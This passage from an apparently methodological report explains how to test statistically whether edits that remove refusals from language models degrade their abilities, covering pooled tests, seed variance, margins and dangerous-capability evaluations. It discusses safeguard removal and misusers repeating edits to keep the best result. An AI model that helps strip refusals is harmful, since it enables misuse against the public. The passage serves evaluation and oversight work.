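Correcting for multiple tests makes losses harder to detect, so someone who wants to report no loss could start with five benchmarks, add fifteen that the edit is unlikely to affect, correct for twenty tests and find no significant loss on any of them. Adding benchmarks doesn't help in this way in a non-inferiority test, because the model has to pass those too.

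Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to reach a single verdict on whether a model got worse. The first pools all the flips as if they came from one large benchmark, the second tests the most striking drop and corrects for having selected it, and the third combines the separate p-values. The choice of method can affect the result. For a Llama model with 8-bit weights, the pooled loss was 0.11 points with a p-value of 0.21, but the test of the most striking drop gave a p-value of 0.014. Pooling is best at finding a small loss spread over many tasks, but it can hide a loss confined to one task, as averaging did for the edited Yi and OLMo models.

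### One edited model is one draw

The intervals so far describe one edited model, so they are the right ones for somebody who plans to use that model. A claim about a method, such as "this way of removing refusals is harmless", also has to cover the other models that the method could produce if it were run again, because fine-tuning shuffles its examples at random and automatic searches start from random candidates. When Young repeated ten searches with a new random seed, the remaining refusals changed significantly in all ten.

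Work on other interventions suggests that variation between training runs can exceed the error from sampling questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the scores of models fine-tuned with the same data and settings but different seeds varied by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports that one self-training method changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points in three runs. The first run used a larger set of problems, but it still showed a gain and the other two still showed losses when all three were scored on the same problems.

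Singh tested two compression methods that each adjust to a small sample of text. In five of eight comparisons, drawing a new sample from the same source reversed which method scored higher. This experiment is the closest parallel to refusal removal, because an edit that estimates a refusal direction also depends on a sample, the prompts it compares. Different prompts could therefore change the edit's side effects.

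Suppose the evaluator in the worked example repeats the edit five times and gets changes of −1.0, +0.4, −2.1, −0.6 and −1.7 points on the same 1,000 questions. The mean is −1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.98, so the standard error over runs is 0.98/√5 = 0.44. With only five runs, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.13, which gives a lower bound of −1.9, so the method seems to pass a 2-point margin.

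But that bound holds only for those 1,000 questions. If the error from sampling questions, after averaging each question's change over the five runs, is 0.70, then

total SE = √(0.44² + 0.70²) = 0.83 points,

and the lower bound falls to about −2.4. The method fails the 2-point margin after all. (Adding the two parts counts a little of the noise twice, so the result is slightly cautious.)

Repeating a test on one fixed model doesn't measure either of these errors. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports that three runs of the same model differed by less than half a point. It warns against using that figure to compare models, because it leaves out the larger uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Repeated runs do provide the baseline flip rate, which was 1.3 to 2.8 percent when Kübler and colleagues reran an unedited model or moved it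 to other software or hardware.

A claim about a method usually extends to other models, and the evidence for that part of the claim is the weakest. In Young's 2025 comparison, the automatic search lowered three models' scores on school mathematics by between 0.2 and 18.8 points. If the three are treated as a sample of the models someone might edit, the 95 percent interval for the mean change runs from a 32-point loss to a 16-point gain. Testing the same three models on more questions would hardly narrow that interval.

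Variation between runs helps a misuser, who can make the edit ten times and keep the best result. An evaluator can imitate this by choosing the best of several edited models on one set of questions and testing that model on another.

### Choosing the margin

The EMA wants the margin justified on both clinical and statistical grounds and gives no single rule for all situations. Margins therefore vary, as in three large trials listed in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026). A trial of a blood-clot drug allowed 3.5 percentage points more clots or deaths, a trial of lower antibiotic doses for children with pneumonia had a margin of 8 points, and a trial of HIV drugs allowed a 12-point lower rate of viral suppression.

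Machine-learning studies often base the margin at least partly on noise. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points because its test can't detect much smaller differences, and *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) cites the variation between seeds as one of three grounds for its margin. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) allows a loss of half the benefit that an established method provides, or two standard errors if that is larger. The two-standard-error option is meant to prevent an impossibly tight margin, but it also allows a larger loss when the test is noisier. In the worked example, two standard errors would be 1.9 points with 1,000 questions and 6.0 with 100. A study whose test is too coarse for the margin that the decision calls for needs a larger test or a weaker claim.

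*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends choosing a margin for a practical reason rather than picking a round number. A round number can also make it hard to see how much a loss matters. For the Qwen model that scored 96.2 percent on GSM8K, a 2-point loss would raise the share of wrong answers from 3.8 to 5.8 percent, an increase of about half.

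When a company uses a non-refusing model as a stand-in in dangerous-capability tests, the margin depends on how far the model's score is below the threshold. In the earlier invented example, the score is 40 and the threshold is 45, so the margin has to be below 5 points. A better method is to add the largest plausible loss to the score. With the worked example's bound of 2.6 points, the original model's level could be as high as 42.6, which is still below the threshold, provided that the loss on dangerous tasks is no larger than on the benchmark. The company has an interest in a generous margin, because a generous margin postpones the safeguards. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore also set the margin before the tests begin, and an outside evaluator or regulator should be able to object.

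The burden of proof is reversed when a developer estimates a misuser's ability, because the developer must prove any loss before subtracting it. This test uses the other end of the interval and needs no margin of harmlessness. In the worked example, the one-sided upper bound is +0.6 points, so the data are compatible with no loss and the developer cannot subtract anything.

An equivalence test is the better choice for studying whether refusal and ability are separate, because an unexpected gain in ability would also show a connection. The margin should be smaller than the effect the rival explanation predicts. For example, if a theory of shared mechanisms implies a loss of at least 4 points on long reasoning, ruling out losses of 3 points or more counts against it, but ruling out only losses of 6 points or more does not. Researchers can set this margin themselves if they publish it before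 running the tests.

Readers will still disagree about margins, so they should be able to apply their own to the results. Singh recommends releasing the outcome for every question, which takes a few megabytes for a typical benchmark.
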